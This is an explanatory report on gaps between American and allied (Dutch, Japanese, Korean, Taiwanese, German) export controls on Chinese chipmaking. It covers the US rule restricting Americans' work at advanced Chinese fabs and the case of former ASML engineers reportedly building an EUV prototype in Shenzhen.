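# Gaps between American and allied chip export controls, including rules on citizens working in Chinese chip plants

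## How chip export controls work and where allies' rules differ

Export controls are laws that require firms and people to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. For most of their history, governments aimed them at weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. On 7 October 2022 the United States aimed them at China's chip industry, restricting China's access to the most powerful AI chips, the machines used to make them, and the labour of Americans in Chinese plants that produce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, set out these rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It cited China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses.

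Chinese chip plants need some products that American companies do not make. The Netherlands and Japan supply machines that have no American substitute, and South Korea has roughly half of the world's capacity to make DRAM, the working memory of computers. These countries have their own export laws, and their governments have matched some American rules but not others. This leaves gaps, which are activities that American rules restrict but a partner country's own law permits. For example, a Chinese plant can lawfully buy products from a Dutch or Japanese firm that an American firm may not sell it. American officials expected this from the start, and one told Reuters in October 2022 that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

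### Making an advanced chip, and the firms that sell the tools

Chips are made on wafers, silicon discs that measure 300 millimetres across in every advanced plant, or fab. The fab builds up each circuit in dozens of layers, repeating much the same cycle for each. A deposition machine lays down a thin film, sometimes one atomic layer at a time. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine uses plasma to carve away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines fire charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical behaviour, wash off stray molecules, or measure whether each layer sits within a few nanometres of its proper place. Cutting, testing and packaging come afterwards, often at another company. Packaging matters a good deal for AI chips because it joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory,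 which consist of DRAM chips connected by vertical wiring through holes in the silicon.

Lithography limits how fine a chip's circuits can be. The most capable machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. The Dutch government has never licensed one for export to China. The next most capable type, immersion DUV, shines deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water. Chinese plants have bought many immersion DUV machines, which can still make quite advanced chips if the plant exposes the same layer several times.

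Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking tools, according to McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee that takes the figure from a congressional investigation. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Applied Materials is strongest in deposition, Lam in etching and KLA in inspection and measurement; Tokyo Electron competes with the first two and also makes the machines that apply the light-sensitive coating. Tools account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced plant. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market in 2023 and 14% of their home market, and McGuire estimates that a plant with nothing but Chinese tools could probably reach only the 90-nanometre generation, which dates from 2004. (McGuire helped to design American controls in government and wants them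 tighter, so the estimates of Chinese weakness come from an interested witness.)

American and Japanese firms sell competing machines for some steps in chipmaking, such as etching. If the United States bans a sale and Japan does not, the Japanese firm can make the sale instead, which the industry calls backfilling. Only Dutch and Japanese companies make immersion lithography machines, so China's access to them depends on what those two governments allow and on what restrictions Washington can impose on the companies.

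### Four kinds of control

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sorts the American controls into four kinds by what triggers the need for a licence.

A list-based control attaches to the item. The American list describes each item by technical parameters, and the entry for lithography machines shows how finely the authors can draw the line. The entry appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A machine with a light source of 193 nanometres or longer falls under it if the machine passes two tests. One concerns the smallest feature it can print, which the rule calculates as

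smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The result must be 45 nanometres or less. A modern immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36, so it passes. A machine without the water film has an aperture of at most about 0.93, which gives about 52, so it falls outside. The other test concerns overlay, the accuracy with which the machine aligns a new pattern on an old one. At 1.50 nanometres or better, the machine needs a licence for anywhere in China. Between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres it falls under a separate entry, and the restriction reaches only certain Chinese plants. A difference of a few tenths of a nanometre therefore decides whether a machine is off limits to a whole country.

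End-user controls restrict sales to particular customers. The United States does this through the Entity List, a register of organisations that exporters may not ship to without a licence. In 2018 Fujian Jinhua became the first Chinese chipmaker on the list and nearly went out of business. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was added in 2020. A company can get around the list by opening a plant under a new name. McGuire describes unlisted plants with ties to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, across the street from listed ones.

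An end-use control depends on what an item will be used for, so it can cover items that appear on no control list. Section 744.23 of the American regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence for any item under American jurisdiction if the exporter knows it will be used to produce chips at a Chinese plant that makes advanced-node chips. An ordinary vacuum fitting therefore needs a licence if it is going to such a plant, but not if it is going to one that makes only older chips. If the exporter does not know what the plant makes, chipmaking tools and materials still need a licence. Packaging and testing do not count as production under this rule. The section also covers listed items that would help a Chinese firm build its own chipmaking tools.

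A services control applies to the work itself, even when no controlled item is transferred. The American rule covers "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, protected individuals, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Under this rule, an American engineer needs a licence to help an advanced Chinese plant with a machine, even if the machine contains nothing American.

Any of these controls except the end-user kind can apply to every buyer in China. American officials adopted countrywide controls after a narrower approach failed. For years they had blocked sales of advanced chips to customers with open ties to the Chinese military but let commercial customers buy the same chips, and shell companies passed them on to the military.

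### What counts as an advanced-node chip

The end-use and services controls both depend on whether a plant makes "advanced-node" chips. The American definition has separate criteria for the three main types of chip: logic chips, which do the calculating; DRAM; and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of slides for exporters from the Bureau of Industry and Security, shows that only the DRAM criteria have changed much.

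| Type of chip | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14-nanometre process or finer, or transistors with a non-planar (raised) structure | No change | No change |
| NAND | 128 layers or more | No change | No change |
| DRAM | 18-nanometre half-pitch or finer | Memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre | Memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections per chip |

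The NAND threshold is very probably 128 layers. Allen and Goldston give that figure, and the Bureau's slides on the 2024 and 2025 amendments contain no change to the NAND part of the rule. McGuire gives the threshold as 144 layers.

Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array. The Bureau stopped using it as a criterion in December 2024 because its concern had moved from fine memory in general to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It set the new thresholds to match the chips in HBM3, a recent generation, and six weeks later widened them to cover the chips in the older HBM2. Memory of that density has other uses, so the Bureau added a count of the vertical connections a chip needs to be stacked. The January 2025 version extended the restrictions on American workers to DRAM plants that the December version had not covered.

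### Reach abroad, and the policy of refusal

The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to apply the four kinds of control to certain goods that foreigners make abroad. A foreign-made item comes under American control if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Because of this rule, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, even though it made the chips in Taiwan. Huawei's revenue fell by 23% between 2019 and 2021.

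The Bureau of Industry and Security writes separate versions of the foreign direct product rule, each for a particular combination of items, destinations and customers. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the rule to chipmaking tools based on the chips inside them. For example, if a Korean company builds an etching machine with a controller chip from a Taiwanese plant that uses American tools, the chip counts as a product of American technology, and so does the machine. Practically every chip comes from a plant with some American equipment, so practically every modern tool falls within the rule, although the 2024 version exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

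No ally has a meaningful equivalent. In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and some other chipmaking chemicals to that country. Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan had no such rule. This largely defeated the purpose of the measure, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite.

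The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat applications. For Chinese-owned advanced plants, American policy is a presumption of denial, so officials normally refuse and the requirement works as a ban. For plants in China that belong to American or allied companies, the policy is a presumption of approval. As an exception under section 744.23, officials review an application case by case when a foreign-made item outside these requirements does the same job as the American one. A gap in an ally's rules can therefore soften American policy by strengthening an American exporter's argument for a licence. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial when its controls took effect in July 2023, according to Reuters.

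### Why the older agreements cannot carry these rules

Most allied export law grew out of four international agreements on weapons proliferation. The most relevant to chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded the Cold War committee that coordinated Western embargoes on the Soviet bloc. Its members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, and each enforces the lists under its own law.

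Wassenaar is poorly suited to controls on Chinese chip plants. Every member must consent to a new entry, and the European Commission has complained that Russia, a member, blocked important controls on emerging technologies. Even when members cooperate, they can add items only about once a year, and a new entry can take up to three years. That is slow for an industry in which the Bureau changed its own DRAM threshold twice in two months. A rule for China alone would also contradict the founding document, under which the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Wassenaar's provision for unlisted goods covers military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and the other agreements deal with nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes, so a plant that makes processors for phones and data centres is hard to fit under any of them.

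Governments that want to go further have to act outside the agreements. Diplomats sometimes call this "Wassenaar minus one", meaning that like-minded members each adopt the same new controls, without Russia. This works only if each government's domestic law lets it control items that the agreements do not list.

### Who can use which control

The table below draws on Allen and Goldston's country chapters and describes the position in March 2025. "Power" means what a country's export law permits, and "in use" means measures against advanced Chinese chip plants or their suppliers.

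| | List-based | End-user | End-use | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In use, countrywide | In use (Entity List) | In use since October 2022 | In use since October 2022 |
| Netherlands, under EU law | In use since 2023, through national lists that apply to all destinations | No power, except through EU sanctions | Power for weapons, certain military uses and cyber-surveillance; not in use | Power for weapons and certain military uses; not in use |
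| Germany, under EU law | In use for some tools since July 2024 | No power, except through EU sanctions | As in the Netherlands | As in the Netherlands |
| Japan | In use since 2023, for all destinations | Power for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses; not in use | Power for weapons of mass destruction; not in use | Power for weapons of mass destruction; not in use |
| South Korea | Power since August 2024; not in use | Power tied to UN sanctions; not in use | Power for weapons of mass destruction; not in use | Power for weapons of mass destruction; not in use |
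| Taiwan | In use: China needs licences for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment | Power through its own entity list; no public use against Chinese chip firms | Power for weapons of mass destruction; not in use | No power in export law |

Taiwan has since changed its end-user controls, adding Huawei and SMIC to its list in June 2025. Taiwan and South Korea also restrict some work for Chinese chipmakers through laws on trade secrets and key technologies, which are separate from their export controls.

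Dutch and Japanese ministers have said that their controls do not single out any country, which is legally true. McGuire looks at what is shipped, and treats the same controls as countrywide restrictions on China that largely match the American ones, except for some immersion DUV machines. Both descriptions can be true, because a government can require a licence for every destination and then refuse mainly applications for exports to China. However, country-neutral rules leave more to the judgement of the officials who handle each case.

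### Missing powers and unused ones

Legal limits mostly do not explain why allies impose fewer list-based controls than the United States. Japan put 23 types of chipmaking tool under licence in 2023 using a foreign trade act that dates from 1949. The Netherlands relied on Article 9 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which lets member states control unlisted items for reasons of public security. Neither government needed a new statute, and both could have acted earlier. Germany used Article 9 and its own national law in July 2024 to control equipment such as dry etchers and wafer inspection tools, and German officials told CSIS that the aim was to align with the American rules. A few months earlier, however, Bloomberg reported that the German government was reluctant to meet an American request to stop shipments to China of optical components from Carl Zeiss, which supplies the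 optics for ASML's machines.

Until August 2024, South Korea's Foreign Trade Act allowed the government to control only items listed under international agreements. An amendment then added items under "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which seems to cover an arrangement among a few allies. By March 2025 the government had not used the new power for advanced chip technology, and it had clear commercial reasons not to. About 60% of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China in 2022, and Samsung and SK Hynix had invested more than $20 billion in plants there.

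The legal gap is widest in end-user controls. The EU and its members cannot list a Chinese chipmaker under export law and would have to use sanctions, which need a unanimous vote of the member governments. Japan has a list of foreign end-users and added 42 entities to it in January 2025, but its criteria concern weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, so a commercial chipmaker does not obviously qualify.

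For end-use and services controls, it is hard to tell whether allies lack the legal power to match the American rules or choose not to use it. Before October 2022 the American services control also covered little beyond weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau extended it to American engineers' work under its existing power by declaring that support for advanced chipmaking in China "could involve" support for such weapons, a judgement Allen and Goldston call novel. Except for Taiwan, the allies in the table have a services power tied to the same weapons but do not regard chipmaking as falling under it. Nothing in the study suggests that their statutes forbid the American reading, though a European court might well take a stricter view of it than American courts have had occasion to. The need for a rule that names no country is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because a services control could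 work like Germany's national list, which German officials told CSIS applies in principle to all countries but effectively exempts allies in practice.

Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal powers does not fully explain the allies' position, and they leave open whether the rest comes from weak political will abroad or clumsy American diplomacy. They treat enforcement as a separate problem. The European Commission processes no licence applications and prosecutes nobody, and TSMC chips turned up in Huawei's AI processors in 2024 despite Taiwan's comparatively strict rules. According to McGuire, allied governments in November 2025 still had no general limits on servicing at advanced Chinese plants or on selling components to Chinese toolmakers, and allied firms kept staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities where American companies had stopped all support.

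## The American rule on working in Chinese chip plants

Two American rules gave American toolmakers legal reasons to stop supporting advanced Chinese plants in October 2022. From 7 October, the end-use control required a licence to supply those plants with parts, software or anything else under American jurisdiction. From 12 October, a new paragraph in section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations also required a licence for certain work by Americans on items outside that jurisdiction, which can include a Dutch machine with a Dutch spare part. An American citizen employed by a Chinese plant could now break American law by repairing such a machine there.

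### The legal route through weapons of mass destruction

Congress has given the government broad power over exports of goods but much narrower power over what Americans do abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists the subjects the narrower power covers: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military intelligence services. Chipmaking is not on the list, so the Bureau of Industry and Security had to connect chipmaking to a listed subject.

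Section 744.6 already prohibited Americans from supporting such weapons programmes without a licence. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the trade body of American chip companies, this approach dates from the early 1990s, when the United States and its allies began to control their citizens' help with weapons programmes even when none of the items involved was controlled. These controls apply when a person knows the work is for a weapons programme, or when the government has told the person that it might contribute to one. Once told, the person needs a licence regardless of what he or she knows.

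The Bureau can give this notice to one person by letter, or to everyone by amending the regulations. In October 2022 it amended the regulations to give notice that work on advanced chips in China could involve support for weapons of mass destruction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that faster chips help weapons designers, who use powerful computers to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, makes it hard for outsiders to tell which chips end up in a weapons laboratory. A rule that depends on the engineer knowing where the chips end up would therefore cover few cases, so the Bureau required a licence "even when the precise end use of such items cannot be determined".

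The best concrete evidence in the Bureau's explanation concerns two Chinese supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2. China's National University of Defense Technology built them with American processors, and American officials believed that China was using them for work on nuclear explosives. This is good evidence that Chinese weapons scientists want fast chips, but little evidence that they depend on chips from Chinese plants, since these processors came from the United States. On that point the Bureau relied on a forecast. It was cutting off American chips in the same rule and did not want China to be able to make its own. The connection between one engineer's repair and a warhead is therefore only a possibility, which is enough under section 744.6.

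### Who is a US person

The rule uses the definition of a US person given above. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), it also covers the foreign branches of American companies. Its "protected individuals" include refugees and people granted asylum.

American citizens and permanent residents are US persons wherever they live, so the rule covers a Chinese-born engineer who became an American citizen and moved back to Shanghai twenty years ago. Being in the United States also makes someone a US person, but only during the stay. A Dutch engineer who works in China could therefore need a licence to talk a Chinese plant through a repair while on a trip to California. Companies are classified by where they are incorporated, so a Singaporean subsidiary of an American toolmaker is not a US person, though its American managers are.

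### What US persons may not do

Section 744.6 defines "support" for weapons programmes very broadly, to include any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the programme. Early press coverage described the chip rule just as broadly, as a ban on helping Chinese chipmakers at all. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, also described it as the first time that export controls on China had extended to people, which is not quite right because the older restrictions on support for weapons and military intelligence already covered Americans' work for China.

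The paragraph on chips is narrower than the general definition. It requires a licence for shipping or transferring items to these plants, for facilitating such a shipment, and for servicing items there, which since 2023 has explicitly included installation. On 28 October 2022, three weeks after it released the rule, the Bureau explained that this covered people who authorise a delivery, carry it out, or service the item. A company later asked whether ordinary employment at an advanced plant was also covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that its guidance listed every activity the chip paragraph covers. The regulation itself now lists the same three activities.

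Working in a Chinese chip plant therefore does not in itself require a licence. The chip paragraph appears not to cover an American who adjusts production recipes at an advanced plant but never repairs, orders or approves foreign equipment. However, anyone who acquired controlled technology in the United States, American or not, needs a licence to pass it on to Chinese nationals. The broad definition of support also still applies to Americans who know that their work helps a weapons programme or a Chinese military intelligence service.

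An American chief executive of a Chinese chipmaker needs a licence to approve the purchase of a Japanese etching machine for an advanced line, even without ever touching the machine, because the approval authorises a delivery. An American assistant who books the freight doesn't need one, because the Bureau excludes administrative and clerical staff who only carry out someone else's decision.

The Semiconductor Industry Association sent the Bureau a list of doubtful cases, and the Bureau's 2023 answers cover most of them. Clerical staff may process orders, send invoices, run computer systems and handle personnel matters. They may also refer business to colleagues who are not US persons, so an American office can lawfully forward an order that an American manager could not approve. The Bureau declined to give a general answer on "management oversight", which depends on whether the manager takes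 part in decisions about restricted shipments. It judges executives by what they knew or should have known, and warned that keeping information from them to avoid the rule may be a violation. Americans at multinational companies can comply by staying out of restricted transactions.

### Which plants count, and what the American has to know

The rule applies at plants that make advanced-node chips, as defined by the thresholds for logic, NAND and DRAM given above. Companies use names such as "14 nanometres" loosely, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* ties the logic threshold to an industry roadmap published in 2016. For DRAM, officials calculate the density of a stack of chips by dividing its total capacity by its footprint. Two stacked chips of 0.12 gigabits per square millimetre each therefore count as 0.24, above the limit of 0.20.

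The rule treats each building as a separate plant. If a company makes 14-nanometre chips in one building and 28-nanometre chips in another on the same campus, only the first building is restricted. If both production lines share a building, the whole building is restricted. The Bureau's 2022 wording covered plants that "fabricate" advanced chips, which some companies read to mean only the clean room. In 2023 the Bureau changed the wording to cover places where "production" occurs. This includes research plants that make advanced chips in small numbers, but not offices where engineers only design them.

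It is still unclear whether the rule covers some borderline plants. *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing, Notification, US Persons Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) describes a question about a research plant that makes only prototypes and cannot produce in volume. The question concerned the end-use control, which uses the same terms as this rule. The Bureau did not answer it and suggested that the company apply for an advisory opinion.

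The 2022 rule covered advanced plants anywhere in China, including those owned by foreign companies. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the current version in the Code of Federal Regulations, instead covers plants whose owner or ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. It therefore no longer covers Americans who service machines at Samsung's plants in China.

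How much the American must know depends on the item.

| What the American knows | Foreign items covered |
|---|---|
| The item is for a plant that makes advanced-node chips | Any item, however ordinary |
| The item is for making chips, but it is unclear whether the plant makes advanced ones | Chipmaking tools and materials, with related software and technology |
| Nothing about the use or the customer | Certain advanced tools on the control list, including some etching, deposition and lithography machines |

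Since November 2023, the rule in the last row has not applied to repair or installation at plants that make only older chips. Companies must research their customers using public information, market data, the capability of the item and the customer's own statements. Several asked the Bureau to publish a list of advanced Chinese plants, arguing that this would save much work and that two exporters could otherwise reach different conclusions about the same customer. The Bureau said it would use the Entity List where it could, but that no list would be complete and companies would still have to check.

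### How officials judge an application

The regulations contain no licence exceptions for this control. An American who wants to repair a machine at an advanced Chinese plant applies for a licence through the Bureau's usual online system, using the form for re-exports of goods and writing "U.S. person activity" in one of its boxes. Applications for Chinese-owned plants face a presumption of denial, as under section 744.23. Officials also consider the level of the technology, the customers, the company's compliance plans and existing contracts.

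The case-by-case review for items with an uncontrolled equivalent applies here too. This is less generous to applicants than the presumption of approval that the Bureau described for such items when explaining the 2023 revision. The Bureau expected the main provision on advanced plants to produce five extra applications a year, compared with about 1,700 for the October 2022 rule as a whole. The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested that such numbers stay low partly because companies that are almost certain of a refusal do not apply.

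### October 2022

Employers reacted before the Bureau had explained what the rule meant. According to a Bloomberg report that Gordon cites, ASML told its staff in the United States on 12 October to stop all engagement with Chinese customers. The next day the *South China Morning Post* reported that Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, had told employees with American nationality to stop work on research projects immediately.

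For the American toolmakers, the evidence from that week is thinner. Gordon reproduces a social media post in which the economist Hao Hong wrote that KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials were pulling out their American staff. McGuire's 2025 testimony supports this but does not show how quickly the staff left. These companies would have had to leave even without the rule on American workers, because their parts and software were under American jurisdiction and already blocked by the end-use control.

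The published counts cover people the rule might affect, not those who left. Gordon, citing *Nikkei Asia*, puts the number of executives and professionals with American citizenship in China's chip industry in the "hundreds". Cao's *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* reports that a review of top executives' profiles published by listed Chinese companies found dozens of American citizens. Several had worked in the American chip industry and become citizens before returning to China.

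Even these figures probably overstate how many people the rule covered. The companies Cao names include AMEC and ACM Research, which make tools, and AmLogic, 3Peak, Starpower and Halo Microelectronics, which are in consumer, analogue and power chips. None of the six is known for running an advanced-node plant, and an American who designs analogue chips for 3Peak does not service machines at one.

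Naura's order seems to have gone beyond the rule for a similar reason. Naura builds machines, and although the end-use control covers American parts for Chinese toolmakers, the rule on persons has no matching provision for Americans who help develop Chinese tools. In January 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the Bureau to confirm this difference, and the Bureau did so in one of its answers that year. In another, it said that Americans who deliver foreign items to a Chinese toolmaker might still need a licence, depending on the item, and that a foreign company directing such deliveries could be put on the Entity List. A cautious Chinese employer therefore still had reason to take its American staff off the work.

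The timing caused some of the alarm. The Bureau announced the exclusion for clerical staff sixteen days after the restriction took effect, and by then executives had already had to consider whether to give up their jobs or their American citizenship. In *Just the Facts*, a JD Supra commentary for clients, lawyers complained that companies should have had the exclusion from the start.

### The exclusion for employees of allied companies

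The 2022 rule applied to Americans regardless of their employer. An American repairing a Dutch machine needed the same licence whether they worked for ASML or SMIC, while Dutch colleagues could do the job without one. A foreign toolmaker with Chinese customers therefore had a good reason not to hire Americans.

The Bureau acknowledged this when it revised the rule in October 2023. Since 17 November 2023, the chip paragraph has not applied to an individual US person who works for, or on behalf of, a company headquartered in the United States or in one of two groups of friendly countries. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are in one group, and Taiwan is in the other. The company must not be majority-owned by a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

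The exclusion depends on which company the person is working for at the time. If an American freelancer repairs machines for ASML in the morning and for a Chinese company in the afternoon, only the work for ASML is exempt.

The exclusion also protects people but not companies, as the law firm Kelley Drye notes in *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements for Updated Semiconductor*. An American company is itself a US person, so Lam Research still needs a licence to service foreign equipment at an advanced Chinese plant, though the engineer it sends does not. The same must be true of a foreign toolmaker's American subsidiary, since it is also organised under American law. The exclusion covers only the chip paragraph, so an American at ASML who knows that a repair will help a nuclear weapons programme still needs a licence.

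The Bureau justified exempting Americans at allied companies partly by the controls that allied governments "maintain or may establish" on the same activities. No ally had yet adopted such controls for chipmaking, as one company had pointed out to the Bureau before the revision.

### One repair, four engineers

Suppose an ASML immersion lithography machine breaks down at a Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced logic chips. The machine, the spare part and the repair instructions are all outside American jurisdiction. Four engineers in China could do the repair.

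| Engineer | 12 October 2022 to 16 November 2023 | Since 17 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) American employed by the plant | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused |
| (b) American employed by ASML | Licence needed, normally refused | No licence needed |
| (c) Dutch citizen employed by ASML | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| (d) Dutch citizen employed by the plant | No licence needed | No licence needed |

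Paragraph (c)(2)(i) of section 744.6, on servicing items at an advanced plant, covers engineer (a). It would also cover engineer (b), but paragraph (d)(4), the exclusion for employees of American and allied companies, now removes the licence requirement. Engineers (c) and (d) are not US persons, so section 744.6 does not apply to them. Dutch law determines whether either needs a Dutch licence.

Small changes to the facts alter these answers. Engineer (d) is in the same position as engineer (a) if engineer (d) has an American green card or gives instructions by telephone during a visit to Texas. If the spare part is under American jurisdiction, section 744.23 requires a licence to supply it to the plant, no matter which engineer fits it. Engineer (a) can probably stay on the plant's payroll and operate the machine once somebody else has repaired it.

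Engineers (a) and (d) have the same employer and do the same work, so a plant that loses (a) can try to hire (d). After November 2023, the American rule on persons stops only one of the four engineers.

### Objections and replies

The burden of the rule falls mostly on Chinese Americans, because they are the most likely to hold both an American passport and a senior job in a Chinese chip company. The rule came eight months after the Biden administration ended the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against technology theft, citing a perception that the programme unfairly targeted people of Chinese origin. In the rule's defence, it applies according to nationality and residence, not ancestry, and the Bureau's clarifications leave many jobs in Chinese companies unaffected. But the 2023 exclusion gave no relief to Americans employed by Chinese companies, who may have to give up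 their jobs.

The definition also gives them a way around the rule. Someone who renounces American citizenship and stays in China is no longer a US person and may service machines at any plant, so the United States loses a citizen without depriving the Chinese plant of its engineer. Technology the engineer learned in the United States remains under control, but a ban on sharing it is harder to enforce than a ban on a visible repair.

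The weapons reasoning also fits badly with the exclusion. If a repair at an advanced plant might contribute to a nuclear weapon, it contributes just as much whether SMIC or ASML employs the American who does it. The Bureau replied that it had to balance security against Americans' ability to work for friendly companies, and that allied governments could control those companies themselves. That is reasonable for a rule about China's chip industry, which this is in practice, but harder to defend if the danger is really a weapon of mass destruction.

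The Semiconductor Industry Association mainly objected that foreigners would replace the Americans. It warned that the rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive" unless close allies soon adopted similar controls, since foreign companies would make the sales and spend the income on research to compete with American ones. It urged the Bureau to press the allies to restrict their own citizens, which it believed Dutch and Japanese law already allowed. Failing that, it wanted the Bureau to temporarily license Americans to provide services for civilian uses wherever foreigners could readily offer the same. The Bureau partly met this request with its more lenient review for items that have an uncontrolled equivalent.

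How easily a plant can replace an American depends on who made the machine. ASML can send a Dutch engineer to repair an ASML machine, so a ban on Americans alone does the plant little harm. For a Lam machine, the knowledge, the software and many of the parts come from an American company, and a foreign engineer is much less useful without them. Most of the restriction on servicing a Lam machine, though, comes from the controls on items. The rule on persons probably does the most harm where an American has skills that no employer can supply on demand, such as running a whole production line, but the Bureau defines servicing narrowly enough that such people can often keep working.

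Withdrawing staff also deprives the American government of a source of information about what a plant is doing. The Bureau noted in 2023 that equipment exporters typically keep people on site to help operate the machines, and it listed this among the safeguards against a plant reselling equipment without permission.

None of these arguments includes a measurement of how the rule on persons affected Chinese production. The association's warnings were predictions, made three months after the rule took effect, and the press counted the people exposed to it. Isolating the rule's effect would require plants that lost their American engineers while keeping access to American parts, software and machines, but the Bureau restricted all of these within five days.

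## Europeans and Japanese in Chinese chip plants

A Chinese employer that loses an American engineer can try to hire a European or a Japanese one. The best-documented case of former ASML staff working for China involves a machine-building laboratory, not a chip plant. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a prototype EUV lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to two people with knowledge of the project, a team of former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines.

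### The Shenzhen prototype

China began an aggressive drive in 2019 to recruit chip specialists working abroad. Policy documents that Reuters reviewed promised recruits help with buying a home, as well as signing bonuses that started at between 3 million and 5 million yuan, or roughly $420,000 to $700,000. One veteran ASML engineer received an identity card in a false name with his bonus, and inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Two Chinese nationals who still worked for ASML in the Netherlands said Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, was also recruited in those years. His team at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shanghai has filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

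Reuters said the team included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, but did not say how many held which passports. Two other people said that some recruits who had become citizens of other countries received Chinese passports and kept both, although China officially prohibits dual citizenship. Some of the engineers were therefore probably Dutch or other Western citizens, while others may never have given up Chinese nationality. A rule on citizens' work would apply only to the Western citizens.

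The Shenzhen team finished the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor because the engineers made it many times larger than an ASML machine to get more power. It generates EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The optics are the weakest part, since the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001 and took until 2019 to reach commercial chip production. The Shenzhen team has some advantages that ASML lacked, including a finished design to copy and second-hand parts from old ASML machines.

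Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, relays a more sceptical analysis by Tom's Hardware, which calls the prototype a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts. Reuters and Tom's Hardware disagree about whether the machine runs, but both say that it has made no chips. Reuters is probably more reliable on whether it runs, because it had sources with knowledge of the project. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, the EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University says that China could manage a one-off demonstration but is unlikely to have a machine for mass production within a decade.

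In October 2026 a different Chinese effort became public. Langdao Silex, founded in 2024 by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts but did not switch it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. A commercial machine needs roughly 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The Tribune article still relied on the Reuters account for the state of the Shenzhen machine. In it, Ahn suggested that China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. That may explain Langdao Silex's trade-fair exhibit, but it does not fit the Shenzhen project, whose staff worked under false names.

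The people who spoke to Reuters said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans' knowledge. This is the judgement of insiders, and the project also involves thousands of other engineers across China, but it is the clearest evidence available that former employees of an allied company gave China something that controls on machines had kept from it.

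### A job, a secret and a controlled technology

A China watcher quoted in Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) called the case a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the engineers did, because the law treats three acts differently.

Taking a job at a Chinese chip plant is the least restricted step. ASML told Reuters that it "cannot control or restrict where former employees work", and European privacy law limits its ability to find out. The EU's trade-secrets directive protects this freedom in general terms. Employers may not use the directive to stop people from applying experience and skills they honestly acquired in the normal course of their work.

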